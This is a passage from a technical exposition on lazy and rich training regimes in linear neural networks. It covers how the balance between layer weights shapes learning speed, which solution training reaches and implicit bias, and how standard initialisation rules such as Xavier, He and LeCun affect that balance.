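On whitened data the best-fitting function is $\beta_*=X^\top y$, and the gradient simplifies to $\beta-\beta_*$. Kunin and colleagues track two quantities: $\mu=a\|w\|$, the length of β with the sign of $a$, and φ, the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $\beta_*$. Written in terms of $a$ and $w$, their equations are

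$$\dot\mu=\left(a^2+\|w\|^2\right)\left(\varphi\|\beta_*\|-\mu\right),\qquad \dot\varphi=\frac{a}{\|w\|}\,\|\beta_*\|\left(1-\varphi^2\right).$$

Under the equation for μ, the neuron's length moves towards $\varphi\|\beta_*\|$, which gives the best fit in its current direction. In the equation for φ, the ratio $a/\|w\|$ sets how fast the neuron turns, because the gradient with respect to $w$ is proportional to $a$, and a step of a given size turns a short vector further than a long one.

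Kunin and colleagues solved the pair of equations by studying the ratio $w^\top\beta_*/a$, which satisfies a standard equation with a known solution. Their solution matched simulated gradient flow for every δ they tried.

### Upstream starts

Take δ = 10 and an initial β of length 0.01. Then $a$ starts at about 3.16 and $\|w\|$ at about 0.003, so $w$ turns a thousand times faster than in a balanced neuron. $M$ is close to $\delta I$, and the equation for β reduces to linear regression with learning rate δ:

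$$\beta(t)\approx\beta_*+(\beta_0-\beta_*)\,e^{-\delta t}.$$

β travels in a straight line to the target, and the loss falls exponentially from the first moment.

For a target of length 1, $a$ rises by only 0.5%, while $w$ grows a hundredfold and turns to point at the target. The neuron's feature $w^\top x$ therefore changes completely, but the NTK barely changes. Because $a$ is nearly constant, the output is nearly linear in $w$, which is enough to make learning lazy. This is the simplest case of the semi-structured lazy regime of Dominé and colleagues. In a ReLU network, turning $w$ also changes which inputs activate the neuron, and this does change the kernel.

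### Balanced starts

When δ = 0 and $a$ is positive, $a$ equals $\|w\|$ throughout, and the equation for φ no longer involves the neuron's size. Its solution is $\varphi=\tanh(c+\|\beta_*\|t)$, where $c$ depends on the starting angle. The neuron therefore takes the same time to turn however small its initial weights are, but it takes longer to grow from smaller ones. If the initial weights are small enough, the neuron aligns before it fits the target.

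If the target has length 1 and β starts at right angles to it with length 0.0001, the neuron points within 6° of the target at $t=3$, but its output has reached only 1% of the target's size. The output reaches half the target's size at about $t=5.3$. If β starts at length 0.01 instead, it has already grown to about half the target's length at $t=3$, and the two phases overlap. The loss barely changes during alignment, which is why researchers call the effect silent alignment. The kernel changes shape in the alignment phase, then grows in the fitting phase with almost no change in shape.

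All this depends on small initial weights. A balanced neuron with large initial weights is lazy, like the scalar network whose weights started at 5.

### Downstream starts and the delayed rich regime

When δ is large and negative, $\|w\|$ dwarfs $a$, and $M$ is close to $|\delta|\,\hat\beta\hat\beta^\top$. β can move quickly only along the line it already lies on. It reaches the best fit on that line, $\mu=\varphi\|\beta_*\|$, within a time of order $1/|\delta|$, and the kernel hardly changes while it does so. Unless the initial direction happened to be right, part of the error remains, and removing it requires the long vector $w$ to turn. Inserting $\mu=\varphi\|\beta_*\|$ into the equation for φ gives

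$$\dot\varphi\approx\frac{\|\beta_*\|^2}{|\delta|}\,\varphi\left(1-\varphi^2\right).$$

β turns at a speed inversely proportional to $|\delta|$. For example, if δ = −10, the target has length 1, and a small β starts 45° away from it, the quick fit is essentially over by $t=0.5$ and removes half the loss. φ then reaches 0.99 at about $t=20$, or about $t=195$ if δ is −100. The kernel turns with β during this slow phase, so a run that looked lazy at first becomes rich. Kunin and colleagues call this the delayed rich regime.

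A downstream neuron also has an option that the others lack. If $w$ starts out pointing away from the target, an upstream or balanced neuron must turn it through more than 90°, because $a$ cannot change sign. In a downstream neuron $a$ can pass through zero and come out with the opposite sign, after which $w$ only has to line up with $-\beta_*$. Kunin and colleagues proved that this happens at most once in a run, and they worked out which starts lead to it. For positive $a_0$ the sign flips when

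$$w_0^\top\beta_*<-\frac{a_0}{2}\left(\delta+\sqrt{\delta^2+4\|\beta_*\|^2}\right).$$

With δ = −10 and a target of length 1, the right-hand side is only $-0.099\,a_0$, so almost any start that points away from the target flips. A start exactly on the boundary converges to a saddle point, where $a=0$ and $w$ is perpendicular to the target, and never learns.

The delayed phase occurs only with at least two inputs. With a single input, β has no direction to change, and $M$ is the number $\sqrt{\delta^2+4\beta^2}$. This depends on the size of δ but not its sign, so upstream and downstream starts are equally lazy.

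### What kernel distance misses

Kernel distance, the measure that Kunin and colleagues use, gives a strange picture of the balanced case. At δ = 0, $M$ is $\|\beta\|$ times $I+\hat\beta\hat\beta^\top$, and kernel distance ignores the factor $\|\beta\|$. Suppose that β starts at right angles to the target in $d$ dimensions and ends up aligned with it. The inner product of the two matrices $I+\hat\beta\hat\beta^\top$ is $d+2$, and each has squared norm $d+3$, so

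$$S=1-\frac{d+2}{d+3}=\frac{1}{d+3}.$$

This is the largest kernel distance that a balanced neuron can reach. It is 0.2 for $d=2$ and under 0.01 for $d=100$. A threshold on kernel distance would therefore classify the balanced neuron as lazy in 100 dimensions, even if its NTK had grown a hundredfold.

One alternative is the relative change in the NTK, which is the norm of the difference between the final and initial matrices divided by the norm of the initial one. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) computes this quantity alongside the cosine similarity of the two matrices. The next table gives both kinds of measure for a neuron whose β starts with length 0.01, at right angles to a target of length 1, and ends at the target.

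| Start | Kernel distance, $d=2$ | Kernel distance, $d=100$ | Relative NTK change, $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream, δ = 10 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Balanced, δ = 0 | 0.20 | 0.0097 | 99 |
| Downstream, δ = −10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.4 |

The upstream neuron is the least rich by both measures. The downstream neuron, which does not turn until late in training, is the richest by kernel distance, while the balanced neuron is the richest by relative change, by a wide margin. Kernel distance ignores the kernel's size. This is defensible if the question is what function the network ends up computing, because multiplying a kernel by a hundred does not change the function that kernel regression fits when trained to zero error. It is a poor choice if the question is whether training was close to linear, because learning speeds up dramatically when the kernel grows a hundredfold. Claims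 that balance gives "more" feature learning in linear models therefore depend on the measure used.

### Which solution training reaches

With full-rank data, every start off the saddle boundary ends at the same β, and δ affects only the path. With fewer examples than inputs, infinitely many β fit the training data exactly, and δ helps to select one. Kunin and colleagues, extending a theorem of Azulay and colleagues, proved that if β never passes through zero and training reaches a perfect fit, the final β solves

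$$\min_{\beta}\;\Psi_\delta(\beta)-\psi_\delta\,\frac{\beta_0^\top\beta}{\|\beta_0\|}\quad\text{subject to } X\beta=y,$$

$$\Psi_\delta(\beta)=\tfrac13\,(\kappa-2\delta)\,\sqrt{\kappa+\delta},\qquad \psi_\delta=\sqrt{\kappa_0-\delta}.$$

Here κ depends on the length of β as before, and $\kappa_0$ is its value at the starting point $\beta_0$. The term $\Psi_\delta$ increases with the length of β, so it favours short solutions. The other term favours solutions that keep the initial direction.

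The formulas follow from a short argument. Because $\dot w=-a\,X^\top(X\beta-y)$, training can only add combinations of the training inputs to $w$, so $w$ ends at $w_0+X^\top\nu$ for some list of coefficients $\nu$. The gradient of $\Psi_\delta$ is $\sqrt{\kappa-\delta}\,\hat\beta$, which equals $\sqrt2\,w$ when $a$ is positive, and the gradient of the other term is $-\sqrt2\,w_0$. At the end of training, the gradient of the whole objective is therefore $\sqrt2\,(w-w_0)=\sqrt2\,X^\top\nu$. Since $\Psi_\delta$ is convex, a solution of $X\beta=y$ minimises the objective among all solutions exactly when the gradient there is a combination of the training inputs, so the final $\beta$ is a minimiser. If $a$ is negative, the signs flip and the same argument works.

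Azulay and colleagues derived their version, which covers δ of zero or more, by a different method. Many results of this kind rewrite training as mirror descent, which applies the ordinary gradient steps to some function's gradient at β instead of to β itself. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, give general conditions under which this rewriting works. It fails for the single neuron because $M^{-1}$ would have to be the matrix of second derivatives of some function, which it is not. Azulay and colleagues therefore multiplied the equation by a positive function of β, a step they call time-warping, which changes how fast β moves along its path but not the path itself. For this neuron, Kunin and colleagues found the function $\sqrt{\kappa+\delta}$, which equals $\sqrt2\,|a|$.

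A dataset with one training example, $x=(1,0)$ with $y=1$, shows the effect of δ. Every $\beta=(1,b)$ fits the example, and the shortest solution has $b=0$. Suppose β starts in the direction $(0,1)$, at right angles to the example. Training never changes the second entry of $w$, so $b$ ends as that entry multiplied by the final $a$.

| Start | Final $b$ if $\|\beta_0\|=0.01$ | Final $b$ if $\|\beta_0\|=0.0001$ |
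|---|---|---|
| Upstream, δ = 10 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| Balanced, δ = 0 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Downstream, δ = −10 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

As the initial β shrinks, the upstream and balanced neurons both approach the shortest solution, though the upstream neuron gets close to it at a larger initial β. The downstream neuron keeps a weight of 3.16 on an input that was zero in all its training data. On the new input $(1,1)$, the upstream, balanced and downstream neurons that started from $\|\beta_0\|=0.01$ would predict 1.01, 1.10 and 4.16, respectively.

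The downstream neuron behaves differently because fixing δ at −10 forces $\|w_0\|$ to be at least $\sqrt{10}$, and training does not change the part of $w_0$ orthogonal to the data. If the initial weights of both layers instead shrink toward zero in a fixed ratio, δ and $w_0$ also go to zero, and even a downstream start leads to the minimum-norm solution.

When the initial weights are small, balance affects how a neuron trains much more than which solution it reaches. An upstream neuron trains lazily and a balanced one richly, but both end near the solution that a plain kernel method would have found. Azulay and colleagues therefore argued that "rich" is a problematic name for the vanishing-weights limit in a network whose solution a kernel can capture, and they proposed "Anti-NTK regime" instead. They still recommended balanced starts because, at intermediate scales, a balanced neuron reaches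 solutions that do not correspond to any kernel norm, whereas a strongly upstream one ends at the solution nearest to its starting point.

In another linear model from the same paper, balance has a much larger effect on the solution that training reaches. A diagonal network gives each input $x_i$ its own pair of weights $u_i$ and $v_i$ and multiplies $x_i$ by their product. A copy of the network is subtracted so that the output starts at zero. Each pair has only one input, so only the size of the imbalance matters. Azulay and colleagues showed that the solution depends on the initial value of $u_i^2+v_i^2$. When it is tiny, training reaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which tends to be sparse. When it is large, training reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Imbalance therefore acts like a larger overall scale. Weights of 0.1 and 0.1 have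 the same product as weights of 1 and 0.01, but $u_i^2+v_i^2$ is about 50 times larger for the unbalanced pair.

In simulations with 100 noisy examples and 1,000 inputs, of which only five mattered, the error on new data moved towards the kernel level as the imbalance became extreme, even when the product of the weights was very small. The task suits the balanced start because finding a sparse target by minimising the sum of absolute weights takes a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, whereas minimising the sum of squares takes a number proportional to the number of inputs.

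## Balance in wide linear networks

A linear network with many hidden neurons and several outputs computes $Ax$ with $A=W_2W_1$, so it can learn several directions at once. Its balance is a matrix, $W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top$, which gradient flow keeps constant. Dominé and colleagues solved the training equations exactly when this matrix equals $\lambda I$. As with the single neuron, training is rich when $\lambda$ is near zero and small weights have to grow, and lazy or delayed when $|\lambda|$ is large. With more than one neuron, training also depends on whether the neurons are balanced only individually or as a whole matrix.

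### The exact solution

Dominé and colleagues assume whitened inputs, a λ-balanced start and a hidden layer exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and the output. The λ-balanced condition itself limits the width. If λ is positive, $W_2^\top W_2=W_1W_1^\top+\lambda I$ must have full rank, which is impossible when there are more hidden neurons than outputs. If λ is negative, there cannot be more hidden neurons than inputs. A hidden layer wider than both the input and the output can therefore be λ-balanced only with λ = 0.

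On whitened inputs the best-fitting matrix, $A_*$, is the average of $yx^\top$ over the examples, and the gradient of the loss with respect to $A$ is $E=A-A_*$. With learning rates of 1, gradient flow is $\dot W_1=-W_2^\top E$ and $\dot W_2=-EW_1^\top$. The trick is to stack the two layers into one matrix and follow its square:

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}W_1^\top\\ W_2\end{pmatrix},\qquad QQ^\top=\begin{pmatrix}W_1^\top W_1 & A^\top\\ A & W_2W_2^\top\end{pmatrix}.$$

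The off-diagonal blocks hold the network's function. The diagonal blocks, together with the data, determine the NTK.

The λ-balanced condition enters at the next step. Since $Q^\top Q=W_1W_1^\top+W_2^\top W_2$, it gives $W_2^\top W_2=\tfrac12(Q^\top Q+\lambda I)$ and $W_1W_1^\top=\tfrac12(Q^\top Q-\lambda I)$. Substituting these into gradient flow yields $\dot Q=FQ-\tfrac12QQ^\top Q$, and hence

$$\frac{d}{dt}QQ^\top=F\,QQ^\top+QQ^\top F-(QQ^\top)^2,\qquad F=\begin{pmatrix}-\frac{\lambda}{2}I & A_*^\top\\ A_* & \frac{\lambda}{2}I\end{pmatrix}.$$

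This is a matrix Riccati equation. With single numbers in place of matrices it reads $\dot q=2Fq-q^2$, the logistic equation that describes S-shaped population growth. Like the logistic equation, it has an explicit solution:

$$QQ^\top(t)=e^{Ft}Q_0\Big[I+Q_0^\top\Big(\int_0^t e^{2Fs}ds\Big)Q_0\Big]^{-1}Q_0^\top e^{Ft}.$$

Kenji Fukumizu introduced this approach in 1998 for λ = 0. Dominé and colleagues extended it to other values of λ and to networks with unequal numbers of inputs and outputs, and their formula matched simulated training at λ = −2, 0 and 2.

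### Sigmoids and exponentials

The solution is easiest to understand through singular values. Any matrix is a sum of separate channels, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a strength given by its singular value. Suppose the network starts with the same directions as $A_*$, so that only the strengths need to change.

Consider one channel of strength $s$ with target strength $s_*$, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the corresponding singular values of the two layers. Then $s=s_1s_2$ and $s_2^2-s_1^2=\lambda$, and $s$ grows by the same equation as the length of a single neuron that already points at its target:

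$$\dot s=(s_1^2+s_2^2)(s_*-s)=\sqrt{\lambda^2+4s^2}\,(s_*-s).$$

Dominé and colleagues write the solution as $s(t)=s(0)+\gamma(t)\,(s_*-s(0))$, where γ rises from 0 to 1, and show that

$$\gamma(t)\to\frac{e^{2s_*t}-1}{e^{2s_*t}-1+s_*/s(0)}\ \text{ as }\lambda\to0,\qquad \gamma(t)\to1-e^{-|\lambda|t}\ \text{ as }\lambda\to\pm\infty.$$

When the channel starts weak, the first curve is a sigmoid that rises slowly at first and then rapidly. The second is an exponential, which is steepest at the beginning.

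A channel with a target of 1 and a start of 0.01 is halfway from its start to its target when $e^{2t}-1=100$ at λ = 0, which gives $t=\tfrac12\ln101\approx2.31$. At λ = 10, it gets there at about $t=\ln2/10\approx0.069$. With a learning rate η, these times are in units of $1/\eta$. The next table adds a second channel with a target of 3 and the same start.

| λ | Half-way time, target 1 | Half-way time, target 3 |
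|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.31 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.068 |

The unbalanced network learns faster, but much of that speed comes from its larger weights. At λ = 10 its larger layer starts with a singular value of about 3.16, whereas both layers of the balanced network start at 0.1. A higher learning rate would also speed up the balanced network, but it would not change the relative timing of the two channels, which is a better sign of the regime. The balanced network takes 2.4 times as long to learn the weak channel as the strong one, while the network with λ = 10 learns both at almost the same time. Learning the strongest channels first can help generalisation when the weak ones are mostly noise.

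Exact balance also has a drawback when a channel starts with the wrong sign. At λ = 0 the speed is $2|s|(s_*-s)$, which vanishes at $s=0$, so in theory the channel shrinks to zero and stays there. In simulations, rounding errors eventually let it escape, after a very long delay. Dominé and colleagues study this as reversal learning, in which a trained network must learn the opposite of what it already knows. Any nonzero λ keeps the speed above zero at $s=0$. For example, to go from −1 to 0.5 with a target of 1, a channel needs about 3.3 units of time at λ = 0.1 and about 7.9 at λ = 0.001.

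### What training leaves in the weights

Apart from exceptional starts such as the reversed one, every λ leads to the same final function, $A_*$. The final error on new data, the sensitivity to noise in the inputs and the amount an earlier task suffers from full training on a new one therefore do not depend on λ. Only the division of $A_*$ between the two layers does. For a channel of strength $s$, the squared singular values of the layers follow the same formulas as a single neuron's squared weights:

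$$s_2^2=\frac{\sqrt{\lambda^2+4s^2}+\lambda}{2},\qquad s_1^2=\frac{\sqrt{\lambda^2+4s^2}-\lambda}{2}.$$

The table gives these values after training on a task with two channels, of strengths 1 and 3.

| λ | Input weights $W_1$ | Output weights $W_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| 2 | 0.41 and 2.16 | 2.41 and 4.16 |
| 10 | 0.10 and 0.83 | 10.10 and 10.83 |

At λ = 0, both layers reflect the task in its true proportions. At λ = 10, the output weights are almost equally strong in the two channels, so they contain almost no information about the task. The input weights are small but depend strongly on the task, and they exaggerate the contrast between the channels, with a ratio of 8.4 instead of 3, because $W_1^\top W_1$ approaches the square of the task's strengths divided by λ. A negative λ swaps the roles of the two layers.

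In the semi-structured lazy regime, the larger layer dominates the NTK and hardly changes, so the NTK stays fixed while the smaller layer encodes the hierarchy of living things. Dominé and colleagues compared this with a network in which both layers started from large random values. Its NTK also stayed fixed, but neither layer learned any task structure. They do not expect the semi-structured regime to carry over to nonlinear networks, where the activation patterns also affect the kernel.

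The division between layers also determines how well the trained network tolerates noise in its weights. If independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ disturbs every weight, the expected loss rises by

$$\tfrac12\sigma^2\left(N_i\|W_2\|_F^2+N_o\|W_1\|_F^2\right)$$

plus a term that does not depend on λ, where $N_i$ and $N_o$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs. When these are equal, the rise is proportional to the sum of $\sqrt{\lambda^2+4s^2}$ over the channels, which is smallest at λ = 0. For a channel of strength 1, this quantity is 2 at λ = 0 and 10.2 at λ = 10, so the balanced network is about five times less sensitive.

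With unequal numbers of inputs and outputs, the best λ is slightly off zero. Each hidden neuron has $N_i$ noisy input weights, and its output weights multiply their noise, so a network with many inputs does better with smaller output weights, meaning a negative λ. With four inputs, two outputs and two channels of strength 1, the best value is about −0.71, which lowers the λ-dependent part of the loss by only 6%. (The noise section of *From Lazy to Rich* prints the two layer norms with the sign of λ reversed, so its condition for the best λ has the wrong sign too.)

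### Network shape and the sign of λ

So far the sign of λ has only decided which layer is larger. It matters much more when the network has unequal numbers of inputs and outputs. On whitened data the function changes according to

$$\dot A=-W_2W_2^\top E-E\,W_1^\top W_1.$$

In a funnel network, which has more inputs than outputs and a hidden layer as narrow as the output, a large positive λ makes $W_2W_2^\top$ close to $\lambda I$. The network can then change $A$ in every direction at once without changing its kernel, so training is lazy. A large negative λ makes $W_1^\top W_1$ dominate. The rank of this matrix is at most the number of hidden neurons, which is smaller than the number of inputs, so the network can respond quickly only to input directions that the input weights already span. If the task depends on other directions, the input weights have to rotate towards them, and training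 goes through the delayed rich regime. The single neuron is an extreme funnel with one output, which is why its upstream starts were lazy and its downstream starts delayed.

An inverted funnel, which widens from input to output, shows the reverse pattern: it is lazy when λ is large and negative, and delayed when λ is large and positive. A square network is lazy in both cases. Dominé and colleagues found that the slow phase has a rate of about $s_*^2/|\lambda|$. For a target of strength 1, the remaining error in $A$ shrinks by a factor of $e$ in about 10 units of time at $|\lambda|=10$ and about 100 at $|\lambda|=100$.

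Experiments on random tasks tested the pattern in three small networks: a square network with two, two and two neurons per layer, a funnel with four, two and two, and an inverted funnel with two, two and four. Between λ = −9 and λ = 9, the kernel distance in the square network peaked at λ = 0. In the funnel it was high for negative λ and near zero for positive λ, and the reverse held in the inverted funnel.

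Kunin and colleagues reached the same conclusions without requiring the whole balance matrix to equal $\lambda I$. They assumed only that the neurons were initialised independently and that their gaps δ were all large and of the same sign. They also analysed networks whose hidden layer is at least as wide as both the input and the output. Such networks are lazy for large gaps of either sign, because the larger layer has enough fixed directions to reach any target.

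### A preference for few singular values

When many matrices fit the data equally well, λ influences which one training favours. Kunin and colleagues showed that, if the balance matrix is $\lambda I$, the equation for $A$ can do without the individual layers:

$$\dot A=-\sqrt{AA^\top+\tfrac{\lambda^2}{4}I}\;E-E\,\sqrt{A^\top A+\tfrac{\lambda^2}{4}I}.$$

This holds for inputs that are not whitened, where $E$ is again the gradient with respect to $A$. It requires as many hidden neurons as outputs when λ is positive, and as many hidden neurons as inputs when λ is negative.

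Each singular value of $A$ then changes at the rate $\dot s=-\sqrt{\lambda^2+4s^2}\,g$, where $g$ is the slope of the loss in $s$. This is mirror descent. To find the potential, choose a function Φ with $\Phi''(s)=1/\sqrt{\lambda^2+4s^2}$, so that the equation becomes $\frac{d}{dt}\Phi'(s)=-g$. Integrating twice gives

$$\Phi(s)=\tfrac12\left[s\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{2s}{|\lambda|}\right)-\tfrac12\sqrt{\lambda^2+4s^2}+\tfrac12|\lambda|\right].$$

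This function, the hyperbolic entropy, penalises each singular value $s$. For large $|\lambda|$ the penalty is close to $s^2/(2|\lambda|)$, so the total is roughly proportional to the sum of squared singular values (an ℓ² penalty). As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the penalty becomes nearly proportional to $s$, so the total becomes nearly proportional to the sum of singular values (an ℓ¹ penalty), which favours low-rank matrices.

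For example, a matrix whose only nonzero singular value is 1 and a matrix with two nonzero singular values of 0.71 have the same sum of squared singular values. Their penalties differ by less than 1% at λ = 10, but at λ = 0.001 the penalty is about 35% larger for the matrix with two. A balanced network therefore tends to fit the data with a few strong channels. However, the singular directions of $A$ also turn during training, so the equation for the singular values alone does not prove that training ends at the matrix with the smallest penalty.

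Kunin and colleagues credit the hyperbolic entropy to Woodworth and colleagues, who found it in 2020 for diagonal linear networks, where it favours sparse solutions. In a wide linear network, the entropy acts on singular values and favours low-rank solutions.

Depth adds a different preference. For a deep linear network with one output and $k$ layers, Kunin and colleagues found that rich training selects the solution that minimises

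$$\frac{k}{k+1}\,\|\beta\|^{\frac{k+1}{k}}-\|\beta_0\|^{-\frac{k-1}{k}}\,\beta_0^\top\beta.$$

When $k=2$, this is the single neuron's rule at δ = 0, up to a constant factor. The pull towards the initial direction has strength $\|\beta_0\|^{1/k}$, so it fades more slowly in deeper networks as $\|\beta_0\|$ shrinks. On the earlier dataset with one example, a balanced two-layer network with an initial length of 0.0001 ended with a weight of 0.010 on the unused input. For four layers, the formula gives 0.10.

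### Does a balanced start always learn richly?

Dominé and colleagues state that a network with λ = 0 finds a rich solution "regardless of the absolute scale" of its weights. This is correct as a statement about the final weights. When $W_2^\top W_2=W_1W_1^\top$,

$$(W_1^\top W_1)^2=W_1^\top W_2^\top W_2W_1=A^\top A,$$

so $W_1^\top W_1=\sqrt{A^\top A}$ throughout training. Any such network that fits the task therefore ends with task-shaped weights, however large they were at the start.

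But the same identity holds before the first step, so the weights always reflect the function the network computes at the time. How much the kernel changes depends on how much that function has to change. If a balanced channel starts at strength 100 and has a target of 101, its learning curve is almost a pure exponential and its contribution to the kernel grows by 1%, which is lazy by any usual standard. The appendix of *From Lazy to Rich* similarly states that for λ = 0 a large starting strength gives exponential, lazy-type curves, but this also requires the start to be close to the target. If a channel starts at 100 with a target of 1, its strength has to shrink a hundredfold, and its contribution to the kernel shrinks with it.

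The experiment appears to support the claim but cannot settle it. In the square network, the kernel distance at the end of training depended only on λ, even though the norm of the initial $A$ varied up to 20. At λ = 0, the kernel distance cannot depend on that norm, because multiplying the initial $A$ by a constant multiplies the initial kernel by the same constant, which does not change the kernel distance, and the final kernel depends only on the target.

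Lazy training usually starts from large weights with zero output. A network with λ = 0 cannot start this way, because $A=0$ forces $W_1=W_2=0$. Balancing each neuron separately does not prevent it, though. The earlier example network, with two cancelling neurons and all four weights equal to 5, had δ = 0 for both neurons and still trained lazily. Its balance matrix is

$$W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&-50\\-50&0\end{pmatrix},$$

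whose eigenvalues are 50 and −50. That network has two hidden neurons for one input and one output, so the width assumption of Dominé and colleagues excludes it as well. Kunin and colleagues write that wide linear networks of every shape become rich as all the neurons' gaps go to zero. This example shows that the statement also needs a small overall scale, or else balance of the whole matrix.

### Lazy and rich training in the same network

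Randomly initialised wide networks are more like the example with cancelling neurons than like a network with λ = 0. Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024), in *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks*, studied two-layer linear networks with many more hidden neurons ($w$) than inputs and outputs ($d$), and with every weight drawn independently from a normal distribution of variance $\sigma^2$. The input weights span a $d$-dimensional subspace of the $w$-dimensional hidden space, and the output weights span another that is nearly orthogonal to it, so the balance matrix has about $d$ eigenvalues near $\sigma^2w$, about $d$ near $-\sigma^2w$, and zeros elsewhere. Neither layer is larger than the other, but the matrix is far from zero unless $\sigma^2w$ is small.

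Tu and colleagues proved that $A$ nevertheless follows the self-contained equation above, approximately and with high probability, with $2\sigma^2w$ in place of $|\lambda|$. Their proof covers gradient flow on general losses that depend on the weights only through $A$, and it does not require whitened inputs. The relative error in the matrices that multiply the gradient is small throughout training, but it does not vanish.

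The speed of learning along a singular value $s$ is proportional to $2\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^4w^2}$. The speed is constant when $s$ is well below the threshold $\sigma^2w$, as in lazy training, and proportional to $s$ when $s$ is well above it, as in a balanced network. One network can be lazy for some singular values and rich for others at the same time. When $w\gg d$, the initial singular values are of order $\sigma^2\sqrt{wd}$, so all of them start in the lazy range, and some may cross the threshold later.

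The two layers align when a channel crosses the threshold. For a channel with input direction $v$ and output direction $u$, the cosine between the hidden vectors $W_1v$ and $W_2^\top u$ is about $s/\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^4w^2}$. If $\sigma^2w=1$, it is 0.10 at $s=0.1$, 0.71 at $s=1$ and 0.995 at $s=10$. The main weakness of exact balance is that a channel can get stuck at the wrong sign. The lazy phase removes this weakness because the speed never reaches zero. It also lets the network line up with the task before its strong channels accelerate.

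Tu and colleagues applied this to a denoising problem, in which the network should recover a low-rank $d\times d$ matrix from a noisy copy. A purely lazy network learns signal and noise at the same relative speed, so its test error never approaches zero. If $\sigma^2w$ is small enough, the signal's few singular values cross the threshold first and converge while the noise is still almost unlearned. In a run with a true matrix of rank five, the five largest singular values sped up as they crossed. Test error was lowest in the short period after they had converged and before the rest caught up, so the benefit depends on stopping training in time. Smaller initial weights gave lower errors but needed longer training.

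The boundary between rich and lazy training lies roughly where $\sigma^2w$ equals the largest singular value of the matrix that the network has to fit, so the same initial weights can lead to rich training on one task and lazy training on another. For a low-rank matrix with entries of order 1, this value is of order $d$, so lazy training needs $\sigma^2w\gg d$. Keeping the initial output small also requires $\sigma^4w\ll1$, and therefore $\sigma^2w\ll\sqrt w$. Both conditions can hold only if $\sqrt w\gg d$. With 100 inputs and 100 outputs, that means far more than 10,000 hidden neurons, which Tu and colleagues suggest could explain why purely lazy training is rare in practice. If the target has full rank and no dominant direction, its largest singular value is only of order $\sqrt d$, and a width well above $d$ is enough.

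## How balanced Xavier and other standard initialisations are

Xavier initialisation and similar rules set the variance of each layer's random weights from that layer's own numbers of inputs and outputs, to keep signals at a steady size through a deep network. They were not designed to balance one layer against the next, so any balance is a by-product. When all layers have the same width, individual neurons start close to balanced. A classifier with hundreds of inputs and ten outputs starts well downstream, meaning that its input weights are much larger than its output weights.

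### What the rules are for

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, wanted to know why gradient descent did so badly on deep networks with random initial weights. They followed signals through a network whose activation function acts like the identity near zero. A neuron with $N_{in}$ inputs adds up $N_{in}$ products of a weight and an input. If the weights are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the sum is $N_{in}\sigma^2$ times that of the inputs. Signals therefore keep their size if $N_{in}\sigma^2=1$. Gradients travel the other way, and each input of the layer collects them from $N_{out}$ outputs, so gradients keep their size if $N_{out}\sigma^2=1$. No single variance satisfies both conditions unless $N_{in}=N_{out}$, and Glorot and Bengio chose a compromise:

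$$\sigma^2=\frac{2}{N_{in}+N_{out}}.$$

Xavier initialisation replaced the common practice of drawing each weight uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{N_{in}}$ and $1/\sqrt{N_{in}}$. That range gives a weight variance of $1/(3N_{in})$, so the variance of the signals falls to a third at every layer. In networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 tanh neurons, the new rule cut the test error from 27.15% to 15.60% on a set of synthetic images of shapes, and from 55.9% to 52.92% on CIFAR-10. It was not designed to promote feature learning, and the theory of lazy training came eight years later.

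The LeCun rule, from *Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998), uses only the forward condition, $\sigma^2=1/N_{in}$. The He rule, from *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), corrects this condition for ReLU. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for half of a symmetric distribution of sums, which halves the mean square of the signal, so the weights need twice the variance, $\sigma^2=2/N_{in}$. With 30 layers, training stalled completely under Xavier but converged under the He rule. With 22 layers, it converged under both, and with 14 layers the final errors were almost the same, 33.90% under Xavier and 33.82% under the He rule.

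*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* also derives a backward version, $\sigma^2=2/N_{out}$, and shows that either version is enough by itself. With the backward version, each layer changes the forward signal by a ratio of two widths, and over many layers all the widths cancel except the first and last. The choice of version makes little difference to signal size in a deep network, but it can reverse the sign of the gap between the weights.

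Software libraries use different defaults. Keras' *Dense layer* uses Xavier with a uniform distribution, and Flax uses the LeCun rule with a normal one. PyTorch's *Linear* layer still draws weights uniformly between $\pm1/\sqrt{N_{in}}$, the scheme that Glorot and Bengio set out to replace. A reply in the forum thread *nn.Linear default weight initialisation assumes leaky relu activation* traces this choice to *Efficient Backprop*, although the resulting variance is only a third of what the LeCun rule prescribes. "Standard initialisation" can therefore mean several schemes, and a PyTorch network with default settings does not start from Xavier.

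### The expected gap

Take a hidden neuron with $N_{in}$ input weights of variance $\sigma_1^2$ and $N_{out}$ output weights of variance $\sigma_2^2$, in a layer of $N_{hid}$ neurons. Its squared input norm is a sum of $N_{in}$ squares, each with mean $\sigma_1^2$, and its squared output norm is a sum of $N_{out}$ squares with mean $\sigma_2^2$. With equal learning rates, the expected gap is

$$E[\delta]=N_{out}\sigma_2^2-N_{in}\sigma_1^2.$$

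The weights of two different neurons are independent, so the off-diagonal entries of the balance matrix average zero. Dominé and colleagues write the expected balance matrix as $E[\delta]$ times the identity.

The two terms are quantities that Glorot and Bengio wanted to equal 1. $N_{out}\sigma_2^2$ is the backward factor of the output weights, and $N_{in}\sigma_1^2$ is the forward factor of the input weights. If every layer could meet both conditions, the expected gap would be zero, so the gap comes from the compromise. Inserting the rules gives

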